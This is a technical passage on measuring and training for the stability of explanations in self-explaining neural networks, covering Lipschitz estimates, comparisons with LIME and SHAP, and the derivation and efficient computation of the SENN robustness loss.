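Random sampling is a poor way to find a maximum. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the Lipschitz ratio from 30 samples within a radius of 0.1. In the sine example, only points within about 0.014 of (1, 1) give a ratio above 200, and 30 points drawn uniformly from the circle have less than an even chance of including one. The problem gets worse with more features. If every pixel of a 784-pixel digit changes by a random amount of up to 0.1, nearly all the resulting images lie at a distance of about 1.6 from the original, so the sample is unlikely to include any short steps.

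Gradient ascent works better for a SENN because θ and h are differentiable, so software can compute how the ratio changes as x′ moves. The search starts at a random point near x, since the ratio is 0/0 at x itself, and repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the ratio. To keep x′ inside the neighbourhood, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a Lagrangian relaxation, which penalises distance from x instead of setting a hard limit. Gradient ascent can get stuck at a local peak, so it should run from several starting points.

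LIME and SHAP do not provide such gradients, and every evaluation means fitting a new explanation. For these methods Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the ratios measured so far and uses it to choose the next x′ to try. They allowed 40 calls for LIME, because of its computing time, and 200 for every other post-hoc method. In the workshop paper, SHAP also got only 40. (Zhu and colleagues credit their 30 samples to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, but neither of the two 2018 papers gives that number.)

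Every search yields a lower bound on the true maximum, since more searching can only raise the largest value found. An upper bound requires a proof. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proves that several post-hoc methods have a guaranteed degree of stability when the model is locally smooth. Search budgets also matter, and forty calls, for example, is a very small budget for an image with 784 adjustable pixels. Methods with unequal budgets are hard to compare, because the one with the smallest budget looks more stable than it is.

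Randomness in the explanation method inflates measured instability. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) describes LIME as unstable by design because it generates a new set of points around the input at each call. Suppose the explanations from two runs on the same input differ by 0.05. Comparing two inputs only 0.001 apart will then give a ratio of explanation change to input distance of around 50, even if the model is perfectly linear, and the ratio grows without limit as the distance shrinks. The remedy is to fix the random seed or average many runs, set a minimum distance between inputs, and report how much the explanation varies when the input does not change.

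The shape of the neighbourhood also matters. The 2018 definition uses a ball, in which the total distance from x is at most ε. In the experiments, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched a box, in which each feature can move by up to ε, because a box is easier to search. With two features the difference is small, but with 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the corners of the box are 2.8 from the centre, 28 times the radius of the ball.

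### What the 2018 comparisons found

The workshop paper compared seven post-hoc methods: LIME, SHAP, occlusion (covering parts of the input and recording the change in output) and four methods based on gradients or on passing scores back through the network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME and SHAP on random forests trained on standard tabular datasets, and found that extremely close inputs could get considerably different explanations. They then tested all seven methods on MNIST digits, computing Lipschitz estimates for 100 images. Small changes to the input significantly affected the explanations from every method, especially LIME. On full-size photographs, the search took too much computation to run on more than a few examples. In one example, the network's probability for "bull mastiff" went from 0.7308 to 0.7307 while the gradient map changed completely.

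Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) concluded that most current methods are not robust, and that methods which perturb the input are less stable than gradient-based ones. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second depends mainly on the experiments on handwritten digits, where the methods' scores were on different scales and the search budgets differed. The results for random forests are also hard to interpret, because a random forest's predictions change in steps, so an abrupt change in the explanation may reflect a real one in the model. In a two-dimensional illustration, LIME and SHAP explanations were both stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably for a small neural network.

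According to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it explains depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see its reliance on background noise, even if that reliance changes from input to input, but the features the model uses consistently are more helpful for understanding the underlying phenomenon.

In the SENN paper, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran the same kind of test on SENN and the post-hoc methods and reported that SENN "consistently and substantially" outperformed all the others. The searches probably did not favour SENN, since its search used gradient ascent, which should find neighbours with larger changes in explanation than Bayesian optimization does with 40 calls for LIME and 200 for the other methods. But the test compares different kinds of explanation. For SENN it measures the change in the weights,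 while SHAP and gradient × input report something closer to contributions, which change even when the model is linear. For example, the weights of f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ are always 3 and 1, so the ratio of their change to the change in the input is zero. Gradient × input gives the scores 3x₁ and x₂, and moving x₁ by 0.1 changes the first score by 0.3, a ratio of 3. Some of SENN's advantage over these methods may come from this difference. A fairer test would compare weights with plain gradients, and contributions with contributions, all computed for the same trained model.

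### Units and rescaling

The denominators differ too. SENN's ratio divides the change in the weights by the change in the concepts, while the other methods' ratios divide by the change in the input. This makes no difference on the tabular datasets, because SENN used the raw inputs as concepts. On MNIST, SENN learned its concepts, so the ratios are in different units and their sizes can't be meaningfully compared.

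Dividing by the change in the concepts also causes two problems. If a change to the image alters the weights but not the concepts, the ratio is infinite. If a tiny change to the image moves the concepts a long way, as an attacker can arrange, the denominator is large and the ratio is small, which suggests stability even though the explanation shown to the user has changed. Also reporting the change per unit of input reveals the second problem.

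Even two SENNs with the same design are hard to compare, because the scale of learned concepts is arbitrary. Multiplying h by 10 and dividing θ by 10 leaves every product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), and therefore every prediction, unchanged. But the numerator of the ratio becomes ten times smaller and the denominator ten times larger, so the ratio falls by a factor of one hundred. A score of 182 becomes 1.82 with no improvement in the explanations. Because the prediction error does not fix the scale of the concepts, two training runs can settle on different scales, and part of the difference between their stability scores may then be a difference in units. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the ratio "unitless", which is true only if the explanation and the input have the same units.

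Raw features have the same problem. For the credit applicant in the first section, a third missed payment changed the weights from (−0.2, 3.0, 0.9) to (−0.2, 2.0, 1.0). The weights changed by 1.0 and the input by one payment, so the ratio is 1.0. If the bank records debt in percent, the debt weight goes from 0.03 to 0.02 instead of from 3.0 to 2.0, and the ratio is 0.10.

The scales therefore have to be fixed before computing a ratio. A simple way is to divide each feature or concept by its standard deviation in the training data and multiply its weight by that standard deviation, which leaves the predictions unchanged. Another is to measure the change in contributions per unit of standardized input. Rescaling the concepts cannot affect this ratio, but the ratio is above zero even for a linear model, so it has to be compared with a linear model's ratio as a baseline.

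### Relative changes and rankings

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, deal with scale by using percentage changes. Their relative input stability is the largest value of

‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

where the inner divisions are entry by entry, and x′ has to get the same predicted class as x. (The 2018 formula has no such condition.) A small constant keeps the denominator from reaching zero. Despite the name, higher values mean less stability. For the credit applicant, the weights change by 0%, 33% and 11% and the missed payments by 50%, which gives 0.70 whether the bank records debt as a fraction or in percent.

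Measuring relative change causes problems near zero. A weight that goes from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a change of 100%, even if it has no practical effect on the prediction. If an applicant has no missed payments, that entry of x is zero, and the formula divides by zero. Many tabular datasets consist largely of zeros and ones, so anyone using this measure has to decide how to treat zeros and report the decision.

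Agarwal and colleagues also argue that explanations should change when the model's behaviour does, even if the two inputs are close. They define two variants with the same numerator. Relative representation stability divides by the percentage change in the network's hidden-layer activations, and relative output stability divides by the change in its raw scores. The output version suits the central problem of built-in weights because it is highest when the explanation changes and the prediction does not. If the raw scores do not change at all, however, the result depends on the small constant in the denominator. The representation version is harder to interpret for built-in weights. The parametrizer's hidden layers produce those weights, so a large change inside the parametrizer would increase the denominator and partly hide the instability that the test should detect.

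The measures were tested on seven explanation methods, including random scores as a control, using three tabular datasets, with 100 test points and 50 perturbed copies of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable by the representation and output measures. It averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, which smooths its explanations.

Explanations can also be compared by how they rank the features. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not affect a ranking, but changing the units of a single feature can change a ranking of weights. Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that two explanations have in common, and rank correlation compares the complete orderings. Both suit users who only see "the three main reasons". But two features with weights of 0.500 and 0.501 can swap places after a negligible change,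 and a large change can leave the order intact, as it did when the credit applicant's debt weight fell by a third. If the ranking uses absolute values, it also misses a weight that goes from 0.9 to −0.9, so changes of sign need a separate count.

Which explanation method appears most stable can depend on the measure. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance on logistic regression and naive Bayes models. Permutation importance was the most robust by two measures based on the top five features, while SHAP was the most robust by the local Lipschitz measure. The Lipschitz values were computed from only three noisy neighbours per input, so the disagreement may partly be due to the small number of neighbours searched.

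### Inputs that no longer resemble data

A search for the worst neighbour can end at an input that could never occur, such as an applicant with 2.03 missed payments. Sarpong and Commey describe the model's behaviour on such inputs as extrapolation, since it never trained on anything like them. The explanation is unstable there, but that may never affect anyone. Some random tests have the same problem. For example, shuffling values can combine a student's age with a pensioner's work history. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reports that a study by Pawlicki tested the stability of SHAP by shuffling values, inserting medians and adding Gaussian noise.

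Klotz and colleagues recommend noise that occurs naturally in the data. Radar images have speckle, which multiplies the signal, while noise in multispectral images is usually additive. A generative model can also produce realistic neighbours, but someone must then validate the model. The sample-based Lipschitz estimate uses only real cases, though very few may be close enough to compare. With 12 independent features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, two randomly chosen people are typically about 4.9 apart, so most neighbourhoods of radius 0.1 will be empty, leaving the stability of most explanations untested.

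Which neighbours to use depends on who supplies the inputs. If anyone can upload an arbitrary image, the worst case over all neighbours matters, including unrealistic ones. A bank that takes its figures from payroll records and wants to treat similar customers alike should compare realistic pairs of customers.

### Current practice

In recent work, Klotz and colleagues tested ten measures of explanation quality on three collections of satellite images. They checked whether each measure's results stayed consistent after small disturbances that kept the predicted label, and changed when disturbances changed the label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the local Lipschitz estimate scored highest, at 0.79, and average sensitivity scored 0.68. Two common measures of faithfulness scored 0.56 and 0.60.

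These scores describe how consistent a measure is, but a consistent measure can still rate bad explanations highly. Klotz and colleagues included a method that assigns random importance to every pixel. By average sensitivity, it was more stable than all five real methods on two of the three collections. They explain that a large set of random values changes relatively little on average when redrawn. They expected the Lipschitz estimate to do better because it uses the maximum instead of the average. On the whole it did, but it still rated random scores as more stable than LIME on all three collections.

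In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose an index equal to 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation. One version measures the change after adding small random noise to the input, and others duplicate a feature, compare successive stages of training or follow a sequence over time. The ranking of methods hardly changed when they switched between three distance measures, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. The index still depends on the scale of the explanation's scores. An average change of 1 gives an index of 0.5, and dividing all the scores by ten raises it to 0.91.

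The index is also designed to measure the effect of typical noise. Integrated gradients scored 0.992 for input noise on CIFAR-10, although deliberately chosen perturbations have substantially changed its explanations on other image networks. Both results can hold because random noise seldom points in the worst direction. Sengupta and colleagues also show that a stable explanation can be uninformative. On the version of the index that follows a sequence over time, a constant explanation scored a perfect 1 and gradient × input only 0.21. Yet a linear model restricted to the features that gradient × input ranked highest explained 87% of the variance in the outcome, while one using the constant explanation's features explained none.

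### What a stability report must state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use post-hoc explanations. It includes the exact output being explained, any normalization or clipping of the scores, the computing budget, the random seeds, the uncertainty, and at least one measure each of stability and faithfulness. Studies of built-in weights need some additional items, mainly the scale of the concepts and the details of the search. A report on the credit model might contain the following (all numbers are invented).

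| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Explanation and output | Contributions to the default score, before any conversion to a probability |
| Scales | Each numeric feature divided by its standard deviation in the training data |
| Test inputs | 500 randomly chosen applicants |
| Neighbourhood | Income-related features move by up to 0.1, missed payments stay fixed, and the score changes by at most 0.05 |
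| Search | Gradient ascent from 20 random starts, 100 steps each; 40 starts raise the 95th percentile by 2% |
| Variation without any change in input | None, because the network is deterministic |
| Largest change per applicant | Median 0.08, 95th percentile 0.90 |
| Change of main reason | Possible for 4% of applicants |
| Baseline | Logistic regression: median 0.05, main reason changes for 1% |
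| Faithfulness | Result of a separate test on the same model |

The 95th percentile shows that a minority of applicants get explanations that depend heavily on tiny details of their file, and the bank can identify these applicants. Judged by the median alone, this model would look almost as stable as logistic regression. Doubling the number of starts checks whether the search had already found most of the instability. If the 95th percentile had doubled as well, the reported figure would reflect the search budget more than the model.

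When the concepts h(x) are learned, the report should also give the largest change in h(x) for the same small changes in the input, because the concepts can change even when the weights that multiply them stay the same.

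## Deriving and computing the SENN robustness loss

Measuring stability requires a search around every input, and repeating that search at every training step would be slow. The robustness loss avoids neighbouring inputs altogether. At each training input it takes the model's true gradient, subtracts the gradient the model would have if its weights were constant, and penalises the length of the difference:

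‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

Here J_h(x) is the Jacobian of the concept encoder, with one row per concept and one column per input feature. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a strength λ, to the prediction error. The loss uses only derivatives at single points, so standard software can compute it, but a low value at the training inputs falls well short of guaranteeing stable weights.

### From the chain rule to the penalty

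Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start from the ideal case in which the weights really are constant. The model is then linear in its concepts, and θᵢ is the slope of f with respect to concept i. To get the slope with respect to input feature j, the chain rule multiplies the effect of the feature on each concept by the effect of that concept on f, and adds up the results:

∂f/∂xⱼ = θ₁ ∂h₁/∂xⱼ + … + θₖ ∂hₖ/∂xⱼ

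For all features at once, this is ∇f = θᵀJ_h. In a real SENN the weights vary with x, so the two sides usually differ, and the robustness loss is the size of the difference.

A more direct condition would require each weight to equal the slope of f with respect to its concept. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe that as hard to enforce and call their own formula a "proxy condition". One difficulty is that the slope may not exist, because the score may not be a function of the concepts. The parametrizer takes the whole input, so two images with identical concept values can get different scores.

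*Concept Gradient* (2022) defines a substitute for such cases, using a generalised inverse of the encoder's Jacobian. If the concepts can vary independently, this amounts to finding the smallest input change that, to a first approximation, raises one concept by one unit and leaves the others alone, then reporting the resulting change in the output. Requiring the weights to match this substitute would be a weaker condition than the robustness loss, which also penalises changes in the weights that come from parts of the input that no concept records. For example, suppose a model has two inputs, a single concept h(x) = x₁, and the weight θ(x) = 1 + x₂. Its prediction is x₁(1 + x₂), and its concept gradient is 1 + x₂, which equals the weight. The robustness loss is still |x₁|, because x₂ changes the weight without changing the concept.

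### The effect that passes through the weights

The product rule shows what the gap between the two gradients consists of. Each term of the prediction is a product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), so the gradient has two parts:

∇f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x) + Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)

The first sum is θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x). Subtracting it leaves the second, so

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖ = ‖Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)‖

An input feature can affect the prediction by changing the concepts or by changing the weights that multiply them. The robustness loss measures the effect through the weights.

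For example, suppose the concepts are the raw features, h(x) = x, and the model computes f(x) = x₁x₂ with the weights θ(x) = (x₂, 0). At the input (3, 2), the weights are (2, 0) and the prediction is 6. The explanation gives x₂ a weight and a contribution of zero, yet raising x₂ from 2 to 2.1 raises the prediction to 6.3, entirely by changing the weight of x₁. The true gradient is (2, 3) and the weights are (2, 0), so the robustness loss is 3. The product rule gives the same number, since x₁ times the gradient of its weight is 3 · (0, 1).

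For the credit applicant from the first section, a third missed payment added 0.7 to the score instead of 0.9. The difference of −0.2 arose because the weights changed too.

In the sum Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x), each concept value multiplies the slope of its weight, so if the value is zero, the weight can change at any rate without adding to the loss. For an applicant with no missed payments, the weight on missed payments could change drastically after a tiny change in income. The contribution would stay at zero, but a customer who reads the weight as the effect a missed payment would have could get very different answers at nearly identical incomes. Large changes in several weights can also cancel in the sum.

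### One training step

The loss contains a derivative, so training has to differentiate twice, first with respect to the input and then with respect to the network's parameters. In pseudocode, one step looks like this:

```
for each batch of inputs x with labels y:
    h = encoder(x)              # k concept values
    θ = parametrizer(x)         # one row of k weights per class
    f = θ h                     # one score per class

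    # first differentiation: with respect to the input
    G = Jacobian of f           # classes × input features
    J = Jacobian of h           # concepts × input features
    robustness = batch mean of ‖G − θ J‖

    total = prediction_error(f, y) + λ · robustness
            + ξ · concept_penalty      # only if h is learned

    # second differentiation: with respect to the parameters
    change all parameters a little in the direction that lowers total
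```

The software library *concept based xai* (Kazhdan, 2022) implements these steps with two nested recorders of operations, one for each differentiation. The 2018 paper states the loss for one output. For several classes, the library combines the differences into one table and takes its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It also computes the same loss on held-out data, which shows whether the weights match the gradient beyond the training inputs.

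A model with a single parameter w illustrates the second differentiation. Let θ(x) = wx, so that f(x) = wx². The slope of f is 2wx and the weight is wx, so the loss, which is the absolute difference between them, is |wx|. At x = 2 and w = 0.5, the loss is 1. Its derivative with respect to w is 2, so lowering w by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.02. Computing the update therefore requires differentiating the slope in x with respect to w, which gives a mixed second derivative.

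ReLU networks can train with this loss even though their second derivatives in the input are zero almost everywhere, because the mixed derivatives are generally not zero. The exception is the biases, the constants that a layer adds before applying the ReLU. Changing them moves the kinks without changing the slopes between them, so when the concepts are the raw features, the biases in a ReLU parametrizer get no training signal from the robustness loss except at the kinks.

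Several mistakes produce code that runs but trains on a different loss. In PyTorch, the first differentiation needs the option `create_graph=True`. Without it, PyTorch treats the computed gradient as a constant, so the update ignores how the gradient depends on the parameters. The function that computes the gradient also matters. In the PyTorch forum thread *How to Penalize Norm of End-to-End Jacobian*, a user got a similar penalty working by replacing `.backward()` with `autograd.grad`. Calling `.backward()` adds its results to the parameters' stored gradients, which the optimizer then uses, while `autograd.grad` only returns them.

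Another mistake is to apply the formula to probabilities. Kazhdan offers an aggregator that turns the class scores into probabilities, and the training step differentiates whatever the aggregator returns. The product rule above holds for the scores, which are sums of weights times concepts, but not for probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, one raw feature, and constant weights of 1 and −1. This is an ordinary linear classifier whose explanations never change, so the robustness loss should be zero everywhere. But the loss computed on the probabilities is 0.71 at x = 0 and approaches 1.41 for large x, so training would penalize this model.

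The norm's gradient is undefined at zero, and some software returns an invalid number there. Adding a tiny constant under the square root prevents this. Squaring the norm also works, but it gives large gaps more weight in the loss and small gaps less.

The robustness loss also depends on units, although less than the stability ratio does, because rescaling the concepts and adjusting the weights to match leaves it unchanged. It does change with the units of the input features. If the bank records debt in percent instead of as a fraction, the debt entry of every gradient becomes a hundred times smaller, and debt contributes almost nothing to the loss. The features should therefore be standardized before training.

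Borrowed code is also worth checking. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a blog post by Aman Hussain, Chris Hoenes, Ivan Bardarov and a fellow student, who re-implemented SENN from scratch, reports what appears to be a major bug in a public implementation. A simple test is to compute the two forms of the loss, ‖∇f − θᵀJ_h‖ and ‖Σ hᵢ∇θᵢ‖, separately for the same network and input. They should agree up to rounding. The loss should be zero when the parametrizer returns constant weights, and 3 for the weights (x₂, 0) at the input (3, 2).

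### The cost in classes and concepts

Reverse-mode automatic differentiation works backwards from the outputs to the inputs. One backward pass takes a vector v with one entry per output and returns the vector-Jacobian product vᵀJ, which is the gradient of the sum of the outputs weighted by v. Computing the full Jacobian J this way takes one pass per row.

With m classes and k concepts, the pseudocode above needs m passes for the scores and k for the concepts. A digit classifier with ten classes and five concepts needs 15, and the second differentiation must go back through all of them. A comment in Kazhdan's code calls the robustness loss the "most expensive" of the losses. Memory use also grows with the number of classes and concepts. As *C-SENN* (2022) shows for a variant of the design, the gradient of the scores has one entry for every pair of input and class, and the encoder's Jacobian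 has one for every pair of concept and input. For a digit image, these are 7,840 and 3,920 numbers. For a photograph with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 classes, the scores' gradient alone has about 150 million entries, which take up 600 megabytes in the usual 32-bit format.

The product rule gives a cheaper way to compute exactly the same loss. For class c, the gap between the two gradients is Σ hᵢ(x)∇θ_cᵢ(x), which is a vector-Jacobian product of the parametrizer, with the concept values as the list v:

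```
for each class c:
    r[c] = gradient with respect to x of Σ v[i] · θ[c,i],
           with v set to the concept values h
robustness = batch mean of the square root of Σ ‖r[c]‖²
```

This method takes one pass per class and never builds the encoder's Jacobian. The software treats the concept values as constants only while differentiating with respect to the input. In the second differentiation, they must depend on the encoder's parameters again. If they are detached from the computation, the loss no longer affects a separate encoder, and only the parametrizer learns from it.

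Computing the loss takes only one extra pass when the concepts are the raw features and the network has a single output. *CoxSE* (Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues, 2024) applies SENN to survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as death or a machine failure. Its network outputs one number, the logarithm of a patient's risk relative to a baseline. Since the concepts are the raw features, the encoder's Jacobian is the identity, and the loss reduces to ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖.

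With hundreds of classes, even one pass per class takes too much computation. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016) faced the same problem with a related penalty on a network's Jacobian, and a simplified version of that penalty uses only one row per training example. The corresponding shortcut for SENN is to compute r[c] for only one class per example. If this is always the correct class, the loss does not constrain the explanations for the other classes, including those that users see when the model is wrong. Picking the class at random avoids this problem but makes the training signal noisier.

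Another shortcut uses random projection, which *DSRNA* (2020) applies to Jacobian norms. It gives each class a random sign s_c, +1 or −1, and computes the gradient of the signed sum over all classes in a single pass. The squared length of the result is

‖Σ s_c r[c]‖² = Σ ‖r[c]‖² + Σ s_c s_d r[c]ᵀr[d]

where the last sum runs over pairs of different classes. Each product of two independent signs is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the last sum averages to zero. A single pass therefore estimates the squared loss without bias, although the estimate for any one example can be far off.

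| Method | Passes, 10 classes and 5 concepts | Passes, 1,000 classes and 20 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Both full Jacobians | 15 | 1,020 |
| One vector-Jacobian product per class | 10 | 1,000 |
| One class per example | 1 | 1 |
| Random signs | 1 | 1 |

Targeting the rate of change of each weight separately would be more direct, because changes in different weights could not cancel out. Computing these rates exactly takes one pass per weight, or 50 passes for the digit classifier and 20,000 for the larger example.

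### Zero loss at the training inputs

When the concepts are the raw features, the robustness loss is ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖. If the loss is zero at some input, the weights equal the gradient at that input. The definition involves no other input.

The loss can be zero at a point where the weights are changing quickly, as the sine example from the second section shows. Its weights, (1, 1) + 2 sin(100(x₁ − 1)) · (−x₂, x₁), equal the gradient at the input (1, 1), so the loss there is zero, but at (1.0157, 1) it is 2.85. The product rule explains the zero. As x₁ increases from 1, the first weight falls at a rate of 200 and the second rises at the same rate. Both features have the value 1, so the two changes cancel in the gradient.

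If the training inputs were spread at random, training would strongly penalize this particular model's sine. Near (1, 1), the loss averages about 1.8 and is below 0.14 at only about 3% of the possible values of x₁.

But the sine can be replaced by any function s(x) that is zero at every training input and has a steep slope there. The extra weights s(x) · (−x₂, x₁) still add nothing to the prediction, and the loss is zero at every training input. Such a function always exists for a finite dataset, though a network may not learn one, since nothing in the training objective rewards it. The risk is larger where the data are sparse, because the weights are then unconstrained over long stretches between training inputs. Evaluating the loss at extra random points and checking it on held-out data narrows those stretches.

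Variables coded as 0 or 1 leave a gap of this kind even in a large dataset, because the loss measures slopes only at those two values. The weights can be flat near both values and still be completely different at 0 and 1, so the loss does not directly discourage a large difference between the explanations of two defendants who differ only in such a variable. A penalty on the difference between two actual cases would capture it. *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2021) takes this approach for time series, replacing the robustness loss with a penalty on the change in the weights from one time step to the next.

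### Zero loss everywhere

Now suppose the loss is zero at every input, apart from possibly the origin. Then θ(x) = ∇f(x) throughout, and since the prediction is θ(x)ᵀx,

f(x) = ∇f(x)ᵀx

Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions identifies the functions with this property. Fix an input x and scale it by a number t > 0. The derivative of f(tx) with respect to t is ∇f(tx)ᵀx, which the equation above turns into f(tx)/t. It follows that the ratio f(tx)/t does not change with t, so

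f(tx) = t f(x)

Functions that satisfy this are homogeneous of degree one, so doubling all the features doubles the prediction. Such a function is linear along any ray from the origin, but the slope can differ from ray to ray, so the function as a whole need not be linear.

For example, a model can compute the distance from the origin, f(x) = ‖x‖, by using the gradient x/‖x‖ as its weights, because xᵀx/‖x‖ = ‖x‖. The loss is then zero everywhere except at the origin, where the gradient does not exist. But the weights are (1, 0) at the input (0.01, 0) and (0, 1) at (0, 0.01), even though the prediction is 0.01 at both. The weights change by 1.41 over a distance of 0.0141, a ratio of 100. At a tenth of the distance from the origin, the ratio would be 1,000.

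For ‖x‖, the ratio is large only near the origin, but other functions with zero loss have unstable weights elsewhere too. Let φ be the angle of the input as seen from the origin, and take

f(x) = ‖x‖ (1 + 0.01 sin(100φ))

This function differs from ‖x‖ by at most 1%. It is homogeneous of degree one, so weights equal to its gradient give zero loss away from the origin. At (1, 0) the weights are (1, 1), and at (0.9995, 0.0314) they are (1.03, −0.97). The prediction is 1 at both inputs, but the second feature counts in favour of the outcome at the first input and against it at the second. The weights are correct at both inputs because they match the slopes, as zero loss guarantees, but zero loss does not limit how much the slopes change between inputs.

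An ordinary network cannot reach zero loss with either function, because the required weights jump at the origin and a standard parametrizer is continuous. Continuity has a surprisingly strong consequence here. Since f(tx) = θ(tx)ᵀ(tx), dividing by t gives

f(x) = f(tx)/t = θ(tx)ᵀx

for every t > 0. As t shrinks to zero, θ(tx) approaches θ(0), so f(x) = θ(0)ᵀx. With continuous weights, zero loss everywhere therefore forces the model to be exactly linear, and its weights, which equal its gradient, are constant.

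This supports a remark by Alabdallah and colleagues that their models become linear when the penalty is very strong. But the argument holds only if the loss is zero all the way to the origin, and training measures the loss only at the data points. A continuous network can equal ‖x‖ exactly outside a disc of radius 0.001 around the origin and smooth it inside the disc. If 1,000 training inputs lie at random in a square of side 2 centered on the origin, the chance that any falls in the disc is about 0.08%, so the measured loss would almost certainly be zero.

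With many features, hardly any data lie near the origin. If 27 features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a typical case is about 5.2 from the origin. A function trained with a strong penalty can then be close to linear along each ray from the origin but far from linear across rays.

### Pressure on the prediction function

Most functions are not homogeneous of degree one, so they cannot have zero loss with any weights. To find the smallest possible loss, multiply the gap between gradient and weights by x. Because θ(x)ᵀx = f(x),

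(∇f(x) − θ(x))ᵀx = ∇f(x)ᵀx − f(x)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left side is never larger in absolute value than ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖ times ‖x‖. Dividing by ‖x‖ gives

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖ ≥ |∇f(x)ᵀx − f(x)| / ‖x‖

The right side contains no weights. It depends only on the prediction function, so better weights cannot reduce it.

For f(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1), so the lower bound on the loss is |2 − 1|/√2, or 0.707. The weights (1, 0) and (2, −1) both give the correct prediction, with losses of 1 and 2.24. Splitting the credit evenly as (0.5, 0.5) gives the minimum loss of 0.707. The loss therefore helps to choose between explanations of the same prediction, but training can only reduce it below 0.707 by changing the function.

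One way to do so is to replace x₁x₂ with a similar function that is homogeneous of degree one, such as √(x₁x₂) for positive inputs. The two functions agree at (1, 1), but at (4, 1) the replacement gives 2 instead of 4. Another way is to shrink the predictions, since multiplying all the weights by 0.9 also multiplies the loss by 0.9. Suppose the model is f(x) = c x₁x₂ with the even split, and training minimises the squared error plus λ times the loss at the single input (1, 1), where the correct answer is 1. The best c is then 1 − 0.354λ, which is 0.965 for λ = 0.1 and 0.646 for λ = 1. In a classifier, smaller scores mean less confident probabilities.

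This pressure is absent when the true function is linear and equals zero at the origin. The tuning results of Alabdallah and colleagues fit this pattern. They simulated 50,000 patients for each of several risk functions and used cross-validation to choose the penalty strength and other settings, such as the number of layers. The chosen strength was 0.5 for the linear log-risk 0.44x₀ + 0.66x₁ + 0.88x₂ and 0.000003 for 3x₀² + 2x₁² + x₂². The choices were similar, 0.5 and 0.000009, for a second model in which each weight depends only on its own feature.

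For the quadratic function, ∇f(x)ᵀx is twice f(x), so the bound is f(x)/‖x‖. At the input (1, 1, 1) this is 3.46, and it holds for any choice of weights. On the linear data the bound is zero, so even a strong penalty does not harm the predictions. The comparison is only suggestive, because the search also changed the other settings.

### What an offset changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave the offset out of their formula, but adding one changes what the loss enforces. Without an offset, the function f(x) = x + 3 has a loss of at least 3/|x| because f(0) is not zero. A constant offset of 3 removes this loss. A survival model like the one in *CoxSE* does not need an offset for this purpose, since adding the same constant to every patient's log-risk leaves their relative risks unchanged.

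Some designs compute the offset afresh for each input, as in the network that Hammer and colleagues studied. The model is then

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx + b(x)

and any smooth function can have zero loss. Set the weights to θ(x) = ∇f(x) and the offset to b(x) = f(x) − ∇f(x)ᵀx. The two parts add up to f(x), and the weights equal the gradient everywhere. In geometric terms, the weights are the slopes of the plane that touches the graph of f at x, and the offset is the height of that plane above the origin.

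For f(x) = x₁x₂, this gives the weights (x₂, x₁) and the offset −x₁x₂. At (1, 1), each feature contributes 1 and the offset subtracts 1. The bound of 0.707 no longer applies, so the loss does not constrain the prediction function.

With the offset, the loss also no longer penalizes instability that comes from curvature. For example, the rippled function x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂) from the second section can have zero loss although its second weight swings between 1 and −1. Without the offset, the loss penalizes this ripple unevenly. It is at least 0.61 at (1, 1) but could be as low as 0.03 at (1, 0.0314).

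| Offset | Functions that allow zero loss everywhere except possibly at the origin | The same with continuous weights, including at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| None | Homogeneous of degree one | Linear, zero at the origin |
| Constant | Homogeneous of degree one plus a constant | Linear plus a constant |
| Computed for each input | Any smooth function | Any smooth function |

A modeller who wants a flexible offset with some protection against curvature can add a separate penalty on the offset's gradient, ∇b(x). If both penalties are zero everywhere, the offset is constant and the second row of the table applies. Another option is to penalise the curvature of f directly. Unlike the first option, this does not depend on which feature values count as zero.

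### Learned concepts

With learned concepts, if the loss is zero everywhere, then ∇f(x) = θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x), so a small change to the input that doesn't change any of the concepts doesn't change the prediction either. If the concepts can vary independently near x, the prediction is locally a function of the concepts only, and the weights are its partial derivatives with respect to them. The weights therefore also depend only on the concepts, as the third condition in the formal definition of SENN requires.

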